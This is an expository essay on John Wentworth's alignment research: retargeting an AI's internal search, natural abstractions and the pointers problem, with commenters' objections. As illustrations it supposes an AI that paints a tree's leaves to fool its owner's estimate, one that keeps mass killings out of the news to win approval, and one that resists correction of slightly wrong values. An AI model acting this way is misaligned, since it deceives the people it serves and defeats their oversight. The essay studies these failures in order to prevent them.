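For goal A, the initial estimate is 4 steps, but the actual route takes 12 because it has to go up to the gap, across and down again. A* starts with the squares at the bottom left, where the totals are lowest, and runs into the wall. To the left of the wall, a square in row $y$ has a total of $4+2y$, so A* moves up row by row until it reaches the gap with a total of 12. The wall doesn't block the route to goal B, so the initial estimate of 8 is exact and A* explores only the squares on its route.

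| Goal | Wall-free estimate | Actual steps | Squares explored, of 21 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4,0) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| B, at (4,4) | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Without any estimate, the algorithm would explore all 21 open squares to reach A and 13 or 14 to reach B. The two runs use the same map, rule for choosing the next square and formula for $h$, and differ only in the goal coordinates.

Now suppose a network instead learns a table of moves for goal A, with one move stored for each square. It reaches A in 12 steps without searching, so nobody could tell the table from the search by watching the route. But the table has no entry for the goal, so engineers who want the network to go to B have nothing to overwrite. Depending on which of the equally short routes it stores, the network might even pass through B on its way down to A. The engineers would have to change some of the moves to the right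 of the wall. The moves to the left would still work, because every route to the far side goes through the gap.

A planner can also reuse the same search for each part of a route. A* can plan a route from S to the gap, which takes 6 steps, and then a route from the gap to the goal, which takes 6 more for A or 2 more for B. The same program solves both problems if it receives a different start and goal. Wentworth's own example was a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, which a planner can divide into a drive to Sacramento and a drive from there to Seattle.

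Knowing where the gap is also improves the estimate. For any square left of the wall, the new estimate is the wall-free distance to the gap plus the wall-free distance from the gap to the goal. From S this gives exactly 12 for A and 8 for B, and A* explores 13 squares on the way to A instead of 16. The new estimate would be wrong on a grid with the gap somewhere else, but it works for every goal on the far side of this wall.

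Wentworth thinks most heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. One reason is that different goals share constraints. A person with little free time benefits from picking a time slot first, whether planning a meeting or a trip to the movies. Another reason is natural abstraction. If distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary variables, plans for many different goals will work by controlling those variables. Saved solutions to common subproblems can also speed up search across many different goals.

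### Why training might produce a search

Wentworth's argument starts from the idea that training favours compact solutions. A compact solution depends on only some of a network's weights, so the others can take many values without spoiling it. It therefore takes up more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to find it. In an idealized network with binary weights, a solution that fixes 100 weights takes up $2^{100}$ times as much of the space as one that fixes 200.

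Varied tasks then favour general solutions. On the grid, a table of moves for one goal has 20 entries. A network that had to reach any of the 21 open squares would need 21 such tables, or 420 entries in total, while A* needs only the map and one program.

A program that solves problems by breaking them into subproblems also has to accept goals other than the final one. Wentworth used this to explain why training might produce a retargetable search even in a system with a single final goal. A search with that goal built in would need extra machinery to solve the subproblems.

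*Searching for Search* also considers modularity, the division of a system into parts that can change separately. If many parts of a network depend closely on each other, most small changes to one part break another and make the network's predictions worse. Gradual training may therefore favour a design that separates the goal from the machinery that uses it, and such a design would be easier to retarget.

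### Why training might not

A retargetable search would be a compact way to do well on varied tasks, but that doesn't mean training would find one. A search is a short program, but it takes a lot of computation to run. For example, a network could memorize good chess openings, or it could work them out by looking ahead at the consequences of each move. Looking ahead takes less storage but is much slower.

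The transformer, the design behind most language models, makes this trade-off harder. It passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it predicts, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The layers also don't share weights, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at five stages, the network has to learn five copies of the evaluator. *Searching for Search* gives this as a reason to doubt that transformers rely much on recursion, although recursion is central to Wentworth's argument for retargetability. These limits apply within each prediction. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can reuse the same layers, and part of the search would then be in the text.

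A reader of John Wentworth's 2025 update raised a more general difficulty about what gradual training can find. If a solution has 1,000 internal parts and does nothing useful until all of them are in place, training has no signal of progress to follow and can find the solution only more or less by chance. The reader estimated that this would take on the order of $e^{1000c}$ updates, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training method. If the network can instead learn the solution in useful pieces, the largest of which has 50 parts, the figure falls to about $e^{50c}$. The reader had not worked this out rigorously, but it means that training could fail to find a compact, general search unless partly built versions of it are already useful.

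Ivan Vendrov, who doubted that training selects for inner search, understood search more narrowly than Wentworth did. He considered a program more search-like the more it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. A* may evaluate millions of candidates on a realistic problem, but a person evaluates perhaps a few dozen and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies, so Vendrov called human reasoning "not very search-like". He objected that Wentworth's definition included every kind of optimization, even Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations directly without trying out candidates.

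Wentworth's broader definition of search seems like the right one for retargeting, because engineers need a goal they can replace, whether or not the AI lists candidate plans. But this definition makes the search harder to find, since the network may contain no list of candidates for a researcher to look for. Researchers also don't know what form the goal would take. A* takes a coordinate as its goal, while Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use, takes a function that scores positions. A learned search might use something else, such as threats in chess that any good plan has to deal with.

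### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that retargeting was an interesting baseline. He still preferred the complicated schemes, partly because they can use interpretability tools that are too weak to help with retargeting. In a scheme called debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools reveal only which neurons are active, one AI could use them to show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

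The complicated schemes also don't need the AI to contain a retargetable search, and Shah thought the systems that matter probably wouldn't contain one. He considered the idea that they would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also expected training to select strongly for efficiency. An AI that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans and choose the best. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the work goes into deciding which plans to consider.

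*Searching for Search* has a way to measure this, in which picking one option out of $2^N$ counts as $N$ bits of optimization. Picking the best of a million plans contributes

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20 \text{ bits},$$

while picking one plan out of $10^{100}$ takes about 332. Whatever came up with the million plans must have contributed the other 312. If engineers changed only the goal that the AI uses for its final choice, it would pick the best of a million plans that were all meant for the old goal.

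Wentworth replied that a search can include its heuristics, as A* does. Shah thought this made retargeting harder, because engineers would have to change the heuristic along with the goal, and a powerful AI's heuristics would be extremely specific. Suppose a network has memorized the exact distance from every square on the grid to A, and engineers change the goal to B but leave those distances in place. A* might then explore 17 squares instead of 9 before it settles on B, because the memorized distances lead it to A first. The wall-free estimate avoids this problem because its formula takes the goal as an input. Wentworth expected trained systems to generate heuristics for each new goal in this way, or to rely on heuristics that suit many goals.

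Shah then described two kinds of AI that Wentworth might have in mind. The first is entirely an A* search with a single built-in goal. Shah saw no reason for this AI to stay general, because training could keep adding heuristics that help only with that goal. The second uses A* as a subroutine, and another part of the AI decides which problems the subroutine should solve. Shah was unsure how retargeting would work in this case, since the important decisions happen outside the subroutine.

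Wentworth meant roughly the second. But he thought the search would choose many of its own subgoals as it breaks a problem into pieces and calls itself on each one. Under his proposal, engineers would leave those calls alone and change only the goal of the "outermost call", which all the others serve. On the grid, the outermost call searches for a route from S to A, and it makes further calls to find a route to the gap and a route onward. If engineers replace only the outermost goal with B, the AI can still plan a route to B through the gap, whereas it could no longer plan its way to the gap if they replaced the goal of every call.

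This partly changed Shah's mind. He accepted that a trained AI could plausibly have this structure and no longer saw strong reasons why retargeting would fail on it, though he expected more problems to appear once someone worked out the details. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the areas they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

One of his questions remained partly open. If engineers can fix the outermost goal to a concept such as human values without crippling the AI, why wouldn't training already have fixed it to a concept of reward? If training favours reward as the goal, it may undo the engineers' edit as soon as it resumes, which would be another reason to retarget regularly during training.

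### Stockfish and competitiveness

Another commenter accepted that a search could be retargetable but doubted that it would then be any good. Stockfish, a powerful chess program, combines a search with heuristics for telling which moves are likely to win. If someone asks it to maximize its pawns instead, the search can still run, but the heuristics are about winning and no longer help. Its endgame table, a store of positions that programmers have already solved, becomes useless as well. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a whole separate learning process. (The goal in the comment was the largest number of pawns a player ever has, which is always eight, because players start with eight and can't gain any. Keeping as many as possible until the end of the game makes the point better.)

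The commenter expected specialized heuristics to make a system many times faster, and gave sorting as an example. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while the quicksort algorithm needs a few dozen comparisons. But quicksort is also retargetable, because it can sort by any rule for which card comes first and gets its speed from structure that all sorting problems share. Stockfish's heuristics are better evidence for the objection, because they would lose most of their value if the goal changed.

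One respondent agreed that specialized methods beat general ones on most tasks, but pointed out that a system made of specialized methods would not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AGIs would account for most of the extreme risk. The commenter answered that even general systems are better at some things than others. People could in principle devote their lives to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. Similarly, a retargeted AI might understand human values perfectly well but be far less effective at promoting them than at whatever it did before. A developer who did not retarget its AI would then have a large advantage.

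How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is. A defender of the proposal thought anyone with good enough interpretability tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then promote human values inefficiently but well enough. Every developer with a powerful AI would have to allow this retargeting. The commenter thought even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap in ability might be enormous.

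Good interpretability tools might still be useful if retargeting turned out to be too expensive. Another reader suggested that developers could use them to check what a model's search is aiming for during training, and start again with different settings if the goal was wrong. Doing so early might save them the expense of a full run. But developers who repeat this until a model passes will sometimes keep one whose goal the tools have misread, much as developers relying on alignment by default will sometimes keep a system that only looks good.

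Developers could also build the search themselves instead of relying on training to produce one. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan towards outcomes with high value. One commenter, who favoured this approach, wanted engineers to find concepts in the world model and set their values by hand. He listed several unsolved problems, including how to decide which values to give to which concepts and how to keep the system safe until it had learned those concepts. New kinds of plan might also create cases where a concept's meaning is unclear. The AI's own intentions might be especially hard to read, because researchers can't show it a picture of an intention and see which neurons respond. Building in the search would therefore deal with the second assumption, but much of the difficulty of using the search would remain.

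### Whether a mind's long-term goals can be replaced

Shah asked whether anyone could easily retarget an adult human if they understood the brain completely and could edit it. He expected the answer to be no. Wentworth thought it was basically yes, though the result would be quite different from a normal person. He thought people clearly have a retargetable search somewhere, because they take on all sorts of jobs and work out how to do them. But they mostly act on habits and remembered solutions, while someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly.

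Readers of John Wentworth's 2025 update returned to this question. One thought that retargeting a mind to human values made no sense, because a mind's values are spread messily across its drives, habits, principles and relationships. This sceptic thought that perhaps a century of research might make it possible to get someone to work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes, but that everything else in the mind would then take over again. Replacing the person's long-term values would therefore be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. The sceptic accused defenders of retargeting of using the short-term ability, which people do have, as evidence for the long-term one.

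A second reader was more hopeful, arguing that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had completely different goals, and that the plans they make aren't much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves, at least over short periods. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it from stopping would already give engineers a lot of control. The reader also pointed out, as Wentworth had, that a mind that solves problems by breaking them into easier ones has to redirect itself constantly.

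The sceptic then imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small edit at the start could make this person spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Solving it would require asking open-ended questions about what to study next, and that habit would also lead them to ask why they were working on the problem at all. An edit that stopped them from asking why might also stop them from solving the problem.

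Planting a false memory of a promised reward might work, but only if the promise was believable, and then someone could probably just offer a real reward. After a few hours of thinking about such cases, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about targeting well-defined research problems, if perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort was enough. Targeting human values still seemed much harder, because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI developed.

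This discussion bears on whether the outermost call exists in the form Wentworth needs. A trained AI might have a search that can be pointed at any goal for a few minutes, while its long-term direction comes from many parts of the system together. Engineers could then find and redirect the search, but the rest of the AI could later give it another goal. An AI doesn't have to be built like a person, so the human example can't settle the question.

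### The yearly plans

Wentworth's original research plan, *The Plan*, did not include retargeting. He aimed directly for an AI that learns human values, which he called ambitious value learning, because he thought it would have the best outcome. He thought AGI was probably 10–15 years away and gave the plan a better than 50/50 chance of working in time. The main strategy he thought might be easier, and in which he saw no likely fatal flaw, was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time.

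By the end of 2022, he had published the retargeting proposal and saw it as one example of a broader strategy in which people read and write an AI's internal language. He thought others could probably relax its rather strong assumptions. He gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge within one or two years on decoding that internal language. This was a large part of why he was optimistic, because he expected much faster progress once the field agreed on its main questions.

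Wentworth then made retargeting the last step of a "median happy trajectory" in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. The trajectory begins with researchers understanding agency and abstraction well enough to build reliable interpretability tools. He preferred to work on problems that would block many different plans, rather than try to make this exact sequence happen, and he thought natural abstraction was the most important of those problems.

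The next year went less well. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped the edits would match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little that they called the project a major mistake. The result is discouraging for retargeting, which also requires finding a concept inside a network and using it. However, Wentworth and Lorell had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest methods. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up on the field converging, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

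The December 2025 update, the latest of these yearly posts, keeps retargeting as the last step but describes the whole sequence as "a median plan" among many possible ones. If AGI comes soon, Wentworth expects to hand some of the research to AIs, but people would still need to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. His main interest is still natural abstraction, and he now studies both which summaries of physical systems survive noise and how trained networks represent what they have learned. He considers the second line of research much less developed, and engineers would need it to write a target into a network's internal language.

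## What the target should be: values, the things people care about, or intentions

Engineers who could write a goal into a network's internal language would still have to choose one. Alignment by default leaves the choice to training, but it too needs the network to hold a concept worth pursuing. Wentworth's 2020 argument called this concept "human values", a phrase that runs together three claims:

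1. The things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions.
2. People's idea of "human values" is a natural abstraction, so an AI that learns about people will form a concept of what they mean by the phrase.
3. The values themselves are a natural abstraction, so even a mind that had never encountered people would tend to have a concept of them.

Suppose a town has to choose between keeping an old oak and widening a road. If the first claim is true, an AI will probably have concepts of the oak and the road. If the second is true, it will also have a concept of what the residents would count as a good outcome. If the third is true, an alien civilization might have independently developed the residents' way of weighing oaks against roads.

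### What Wentworth asserts

Wentworth has consistently stood by the first claim but been much less sure of the third. In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, he wrote that people care about trees and cars, but not about quantum fields or "head or thumb but not any other body part", a category a commenter had made up as an example of an unnatural concept.

The post doesn't make this distinction, and its 70% estimate is about values. When a December 2021 article repeated the estimate, Wentworth replied that the 70% had been for both the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and the inputs being natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. Because this claim is weaker than the one in the post, the higher number doesn't show that he had become more confident in the first step of alignment by default, and it can't simply replace the 70% in the calculation of the strategy's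 chances.

In the same reply, he called it more uncertain whether values are natural in their own right. He thought the main argument against it was that people from distant cultures can value quite different things. The article's author answered that such people can at least argue about liberty, for example, which requires some shared concept of it. This only weakly supports the first claim, because human brains are all very similar and global influences such as European imperialism have shaped every culture.

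A reader later reported that Wentworth had disavowed the 2020 argument, then clarified that this meant only the idea that some natural abstraction points to human values. Wentworth himself said, more mildly, that he was "agnostic" about whether human values are a natural abstraction, and that the 2020 post had done a poor job of separating human values from their inputs. So he stopped asserting part of the argument without saying that it was false. His 2023 restatement, which a critic quoted in reply to his 2025 update, refers to "basically-human-like internal concepts corresponding to whatever stuff humans want", which fits the first claim better than the third.

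The first claim isn't enough for either strategy. An AI could have excellent concepts of oaks, roads and people but no usable concept of what the people want done about the oak.

### People's idea of values

Wentworth's best evidence for the second claim is a quick test he proposed in 2020. A concept is probably natural if people can usually work out what someone means by it from a few examples, without a formal definition. For example, someone who sees five pictures of trees can pick out the trees in another five pictures. He thought "human values" obviously passed, while people usually get evolutionary fitness wrong until they see the definition. He also noted that all the information about a person's values is inside that person, while an organism's fitness also depends on its surroundings. He didn't feel he fully understood why this mattered.

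Ben Pace objected that the test measures what comes easily to human brains. "Thor caused the thunder" sounds simpler to most people than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but the equations are mathematically simpler, and true. Wentworth replied that people often give terrible explanations but predict everyday events quite well, because they have seen so much data. Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that people can easily imagine things that can't exist. For example, a voting rule that meets all the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem seems like a good idea, but the theorem proves that none can exist. Wentworth agreed that a high-level concept may correspond to nothing, and added that in that case nobody should find data supporting its existence. "Human values" might have the same defect if people assume that their preferences are more consistent than they are.

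A reader of Wentworth's clarification used shapes to explain the difference between the second and third claims. Most civilizations would have a concept of a sphere. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a shorthand for it. The reader thought human values were like the body, too peculiar for an alien to think of independently but something an AI would learn about from people. There might be several valid answers to what one person values, and several ways to combine different people's values, but the reader hoped for a short list. Such a concept of human values would probably be enough for retargeting. It would help less in designing a training process that makes altruism grow inside an AI, since nothing would pull the AI's own preferences towards the human version.

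Of the two claims about values, the second seems more plausible, at least for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing about what people want.

### The pointers problem

Suppose a gardener wants the tree outside her window to be healthy. She doesn't just want to believe it is. But "tree" is a variable in her model of the world, which she infers from patches of colour and other sense data. To help her, an AI has to work out what in the world this variable refers to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth called the general version of this difficulty the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

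He treated a person as an ideal decision-maker with a model $M$ of the world. Write $X$ for the model's latent variables, which the person infers and never observes directly, and $o$ for what they have observed. The person takes the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[u(X)\mid do(a),\,o\big],$$

where $u$ is how much they value each state of $X$. The expectation is only the person's estimate of $u(X)$. What they want is for $u(X)$ itself to be high, even where they will never find out.

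Some invented numbers show how the two can come apart. The gardener thinks her tree has a 70% chance of being healthy, and she is right. A healthy tree has green leaves 95% of the time and a sick one 20% of the time, so if she sees green leaves, her confidence that the tree is healthy rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.95}{0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.2}\approx 92\%.$$

If the leaves aren't green, the tree's chance of being healthy falls to about 13%. An AI can secretly treat the tree, which raises that chance to 90%, or paint the leaves green.

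| AI's action | Chance that the tree is healthy | Gardener's average confidence that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the tree | 90% | 82% |
| Paint the leaves | 70% | 92% |

An AI that maximizes her estimate of the tree's health paints the leaves. To make it treat the tree instead, designers have to define the tree's actual health separately from her estimate. If the AI adopts her model, it also adopts her mistakes, and may try to save a tree that has only dropped its leaves for winter. If it uses a better model of its own, that model might track cells or molecules and have no variable for "tree", which would leave $u$ without an input.

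Sometimes the variable a person cares about refers to nothing real, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. One reader thought no general translation rule should settle such cases, because the right answer depends on the person. On learning that there are no ghosts, one believer might drop the wish, while another might decide that they had really cared about respect for the dead all along.

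Asking people more questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person doesn't notice a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news, and marks a world down only when mass graves appear in news broadcasts, so the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. If people ranked the AI's possible actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. People's behaviour also can't reveal how much they care about strangers whose lives their choices will never affect.

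Natural abstraction offers a partial answer. Trees form a repeating pattern, and an alien could discover that examining one tree gives information about others. If the gardener and the AI both have a variable for this pattern, the AI can take her wish to be about the pattern itself and treat the tree. This is why the first claim matters so much to Wentworth. The mathematics of natural latents addresses whether two agents' variables must match. But a matching variable only makes a pointer possible, and somebody or some training process still has to connect that variable to the AI's goal.

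A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), adds that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize, because of Goodhart's law. Even a perfect model of a person would be an unsafe judge of the AI's options, because the AI would search for options that look good to the modelled person, including ones that only look good, such as painted leaves.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

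A reader of John Wentworth's 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist but thought the plan would fail on the concepts that matter most. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, but an AI with a different design may have much less use for them.

This critic also worried about how values change. What people decide to value as they learn and reflect seems to depend on the structure of their minds, so an AI that starts with the right concepts could still develop them in a different direction. For example, a person and an AI might agree today about which acts are kind, but after years of reflection, only the person might extend kindness to insects. The critic concluded that unless the AI shares the human mind's architecture, as Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI proposes, designers need an indirect target. The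 usual candidate is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But the critic doubted that an AI would learn this concept without special teaching, and couldn't see how engineers would point a search at it even if it did.

Another reader replied that an AI can contain human value concepts without anyone being able to point to them. Good outcomes require both that the AI has the concepts and that people can point to them. A human-like architecture makes the first more likely but doesn't make the second easier.

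The comparison with the shape of the human body answers part of the first worry. An AI doesn't have to find jokes funny to learn which jokes people laugh at. Wentworth similarly argued that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would soon recognize it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. He expected AIs to differ from people mostly because of what each had observed, since he thought enough data would outweigh different starting assumptions. These arguments help much less with the second worry, because human writing records what people value now and how a few societies changed their minds, but has no examples of what everyone would want after centuries of careful thought.

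Wentworth suspected that niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" as a whole, but he wasn't very confident. He agreed with a point he credited to Nate Soares of MIRI, that the human versions of these concepts might be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. A language model learns in roughly such an environment, but the concepts of an AI that later deals mostly with other AIs could drift.

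Research on natural latents has so far done little to settle this. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to the same examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. For the harder cases, it also mentions Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might share no reflective concepts with humans, and Charlie Steiner's worry that there will be too many concepts of human values.

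One reader wanted to add honesty to the list. People who set ant traps deceive the ants into carrying poison home, but hardly anyone would call this dishonest, because people don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. If honesty applies only between agents of similar ability who have reasons to trade, a superintelligence might understand the concept perfectly and not apply it to people. Others said that ambushes in war deceive the enemy but seem different from luring soldiers into a trap with a white flag. They suggested that a word like "honesty" already contains a judgement that the behaviour is good. An AI would need to learn whose judgement that is. This difficulty is more serious than the fuzzy edge of "tree", because it concerns who the concept covers rather than how to classify borderline examples.

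### Four candidate targets

Wentworth left the choice of target to be settled by experiment, but the candidates differ in how likely an AI is to learn them, how hard they are to express in the AI's terms, and how much harm a small error would do.

Human values would be the best target if engineers got them exactly right. Wentworth also expected an AI that pursued them to accept a good deal of correction, because people want AIs to accept it. But he explained in 2020 that he didn't know what a function representing values should take as input or return. A system that pursues slightly wrong values might also have no reason to let anyone fix them.

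An AI is arguably more likely to learn the user's intention, a target often called "do what I mean". One reader argued that every instruction compresses a plan from the speaker's model into a few words, which the listener has to expand using a different model. "Look after the tree" leaves out almost everything the gardener has in mind. Any advanced agent must constantly translate between rough descriptions and detailed models, so it will probably have general machinery for this. Wentworth largely accepted the argument but asked how safe the target would be. Targeting intentions doesn't avoid the pointers problem, since the AI has to solve that problem whenever it interprets an instruction. A user can correct some misunderstandings, but faithful obedience doesn't protect against a user who means harm.

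Imitating a person mostly avoids the pointers problem, because the target is behaviour that an AI can observe. It is also close to what language models already do in pretraining. Wentworth thought the problems with imitation came instead from the shortcomings of people, especially in groups. He saw a further limit in a commenter's suggestion to have an AI predict what alignment researchers would write. Predicting what they would write today wouldn't solve the problems they haven't solved. To write something they couldn't have written yet, the AI would have to extrapolate beyond its data, and people would have to worry about how it did so.

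For a long time, Wentworth wasn't convinced that corrigibility was a single concept. Lists of its requirements looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks, and MIRI's attempts to formalize it had clashed with expected utility maximization, the standard theory of rational choice. An argument from Yudkowsky made him reconsider. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that builds a second AI, and knows it may make mistakes building it, has reasons to want the second one to accept correction, so minds quite unlike humans might arrive at the same idea. A commenter found this circular, because if corrigibility isn't natural, those AIs will control their successors in some other way and never form the concept. Wentworth ended up thinking that corrigibility might be a natural concept, but he wasn't convinced that it was.

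With corrigibility, small errors may be recoverable. John Maxwell, a commenter on the 2020 post, argued that a loyal AI servant wouldn't have to be a brilliant philosopher, because people could take their time over the difficult questions about values. But an error is recoverable only if it leaves the AI willing to accept correction.

| Target | Likely to be learned? | Can engineers write it in the AI's concepts? | If it is slightly wrong |
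|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | People's idea of them, probably; the values themselves, uncertain | Nobody knows what form it would take | Possibly disastrous, and the AI may resist correction |
| User's intention | Plausible, since capable agents have to interpret instructions | The AI must also identify whose intention counts | Often fixable by the user, unless the first mistake is irreversible |
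| Imitating a person | Very likely for systems that predict human behaviour | Easiest, because the target is observable | Copies human faults and may fail outside its data |
| Corrigibility | Disputed | No agreed definition | Recoverable if the AI still accepts correction |

On these three questions, values look like the worst first target, even though they are what people ultimately want an AI to serve. Aiming at intentions or corrigibility gives people some chance to notice a mistake. Imitation is the easiest target to specify, but an AI that only imitates people may be less useful than a competitor's AI with a different target.

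A sceptic in the discussion of the 2025 update considered giving the AI a narrower target: making digital copies of human minds, which would then work out how to prevent dangerous AI. This would avoid writing values into the AI. But the sceptic thought that rival developers would probably build something dangerous first, and that an AI improving itself might pass through the useful range of ability in a few days.

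### Whether the target keeps its meaning

Even a well-chosen concept may be too vague to serve as a goal. One critic of retargeting illustrated this problem of pointer resolution with an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern listener can see that the altruist cares about something real, perhaps the capacity to suffer, but "soul" is a poor pointer to it.

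The critic expected AIs to have similar concepts. But a network learns to represent things only as precisely as its training task requires, so it may have a real but blurry concept of what people value. Pointing the search at this concept would probably produce good behaviour for a while. Then, as the AI learned finer distinctions, the concept could develop in any of several directions. Engineers who knew the target precisely couldn't simply supply the missing detail, because retargeting uses the concepts the AI already has.

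Wentworth's comparison of concepts to clusters of data points doesn't remove this worry. When he repeated it in 2022, a commenter replied that a cluster's position and shape still vary somewhat with the training data, and that most of the danger may come from actions near its edges. That seems right for a powerful planner, which will look for unusual options and is likely to find cases that the training data left unclear.

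The critic who objected to low-resolution pointers suggested retargeting at every step of training, for example by including the target in the reward, so that the AI keeps refining the concept as it learns. But the target must then be specified in the reward, and a poor specification brings back the proxy problem that retargeting was meant to avoid.

The other option is to let the AI translate its old goal into its new concepts, as Wentworth hoped a sufficiently competent AI would. But competence alone doesn't determine the translation. An AI that once aimed to protect "souls" could switch to protecting creatures that suffer, creatures that reason, or nothing at all, and each choice would be consistent with everything it knows about the world. Only the altruist's own preferences favour one of them. An AI aimed at its user's intention or at corrigibility could ask which translation to use,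 provided that it could still identify whom to ask after its concepts changed.

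## What the mathematics of natural abstraction proves

If an AI's concepts change as it learns, its goal survives only if the new concepts can still express the old ones. Wentworth and Lorell proved, in a few lines, that under certain conditions a concept in one agent's model of the world can be worked out from another agent's model. The agents can be a person and an AI, or the same AI at two stages of training. The theorem is narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it covers only the information in a model, not how a network stores it.

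### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's earlier *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually scrambled by the end, though the length of the message may survive. The paper treats the physical world in the same way. Many layers of air separate a hot toaster from a thermometer across the room, and each layer passes on what it received from the one before, with some noise. Over a long enough chain, information is lost unless the later steps pass it on almost perfectly.

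The mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ is the number of bits of information that the message after $n$ steps, $M_n$, contains about the original message, $M_0$. It can't increase along the chain, because each player hears only the previous player, and it can't fall below zero. It therefore has to level off, after which each step loses almost no information about $M_0$.

The information about the original message often levels off at zero. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time. The first player to hear it has 0.92 bits of information about the original. After 10 steps 0.56 bits remain, and after 100 steps only 0.013.

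A step preserves information perfectly only if some feature of one message always equals some feature of the next:

$$f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1}) \quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. The feature must also contain everything that can be learned about the original from either message. In the game the feature might be the length of the message, and in the box of gas it includes the total energy.

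The constraint has to be exact only in the limit, which leaves a loophole. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a random error of typical size $\sigma$, so the length of any one string drifts further from the original. But each round has twice as many strings as the last, so the errors it adds cancel more fully in the average. After many rounds, the average length is still within about $\sigma$ of the original.

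One reader found the mathematics nearly tautological. By the reader's account, predicting $M_0$ from $M_n$ requires remembering only what $M_n$ implies about $M_0$, and the uncertainty about $M_0$ eventually stops growing. The formal proof by Chan, Lang and Jenner in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) supports this reading, because the summary it uses is the whole probability distribution $P(M_0\mid M_n)$. Every chain has such a distribution, however complicated. The theorem therefore shows that a summary stabilizes over long distances, but not that the summary is as compact as a temperature.

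The theorem is about predicting one fixed thing as the observer moves further away from it. A mind has to predict many different things from wherever it is, and the theorem doesn't show that one small summary is enough to predict them all.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the long chain with as few as two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

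- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other, so $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0$.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$.

Here $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so these quantities only have to be small.

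The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either chunk gives nearly the same reading, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, since any small patch of the frame shows it, but it may not mediate, because the same evening light can also affect both of two patches. The bias of a die mediates but is not redundant if each part is a single roll, because the rolls are independent given the bias, but one roll gives very little information about it.

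Some pairs of variables have no informative natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of $X_1$ always equals some feature of $X_2$ and this shared feature accounts for all the dependence between them. For example, a father's height partly predicts his son's, but no feature of the father's height determines any feature of the son's.

### Finding one agent's concept in another's model

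Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $R$ is redundant, meaning it can be read from either part alone. Bob's variable $M$ mediates, so anything the two parts have in common has to go through it. $M$ may be much more complicated than $R$, but Bob could in principle work out $R$ from $M$, because $R$ is something the parts have in common.

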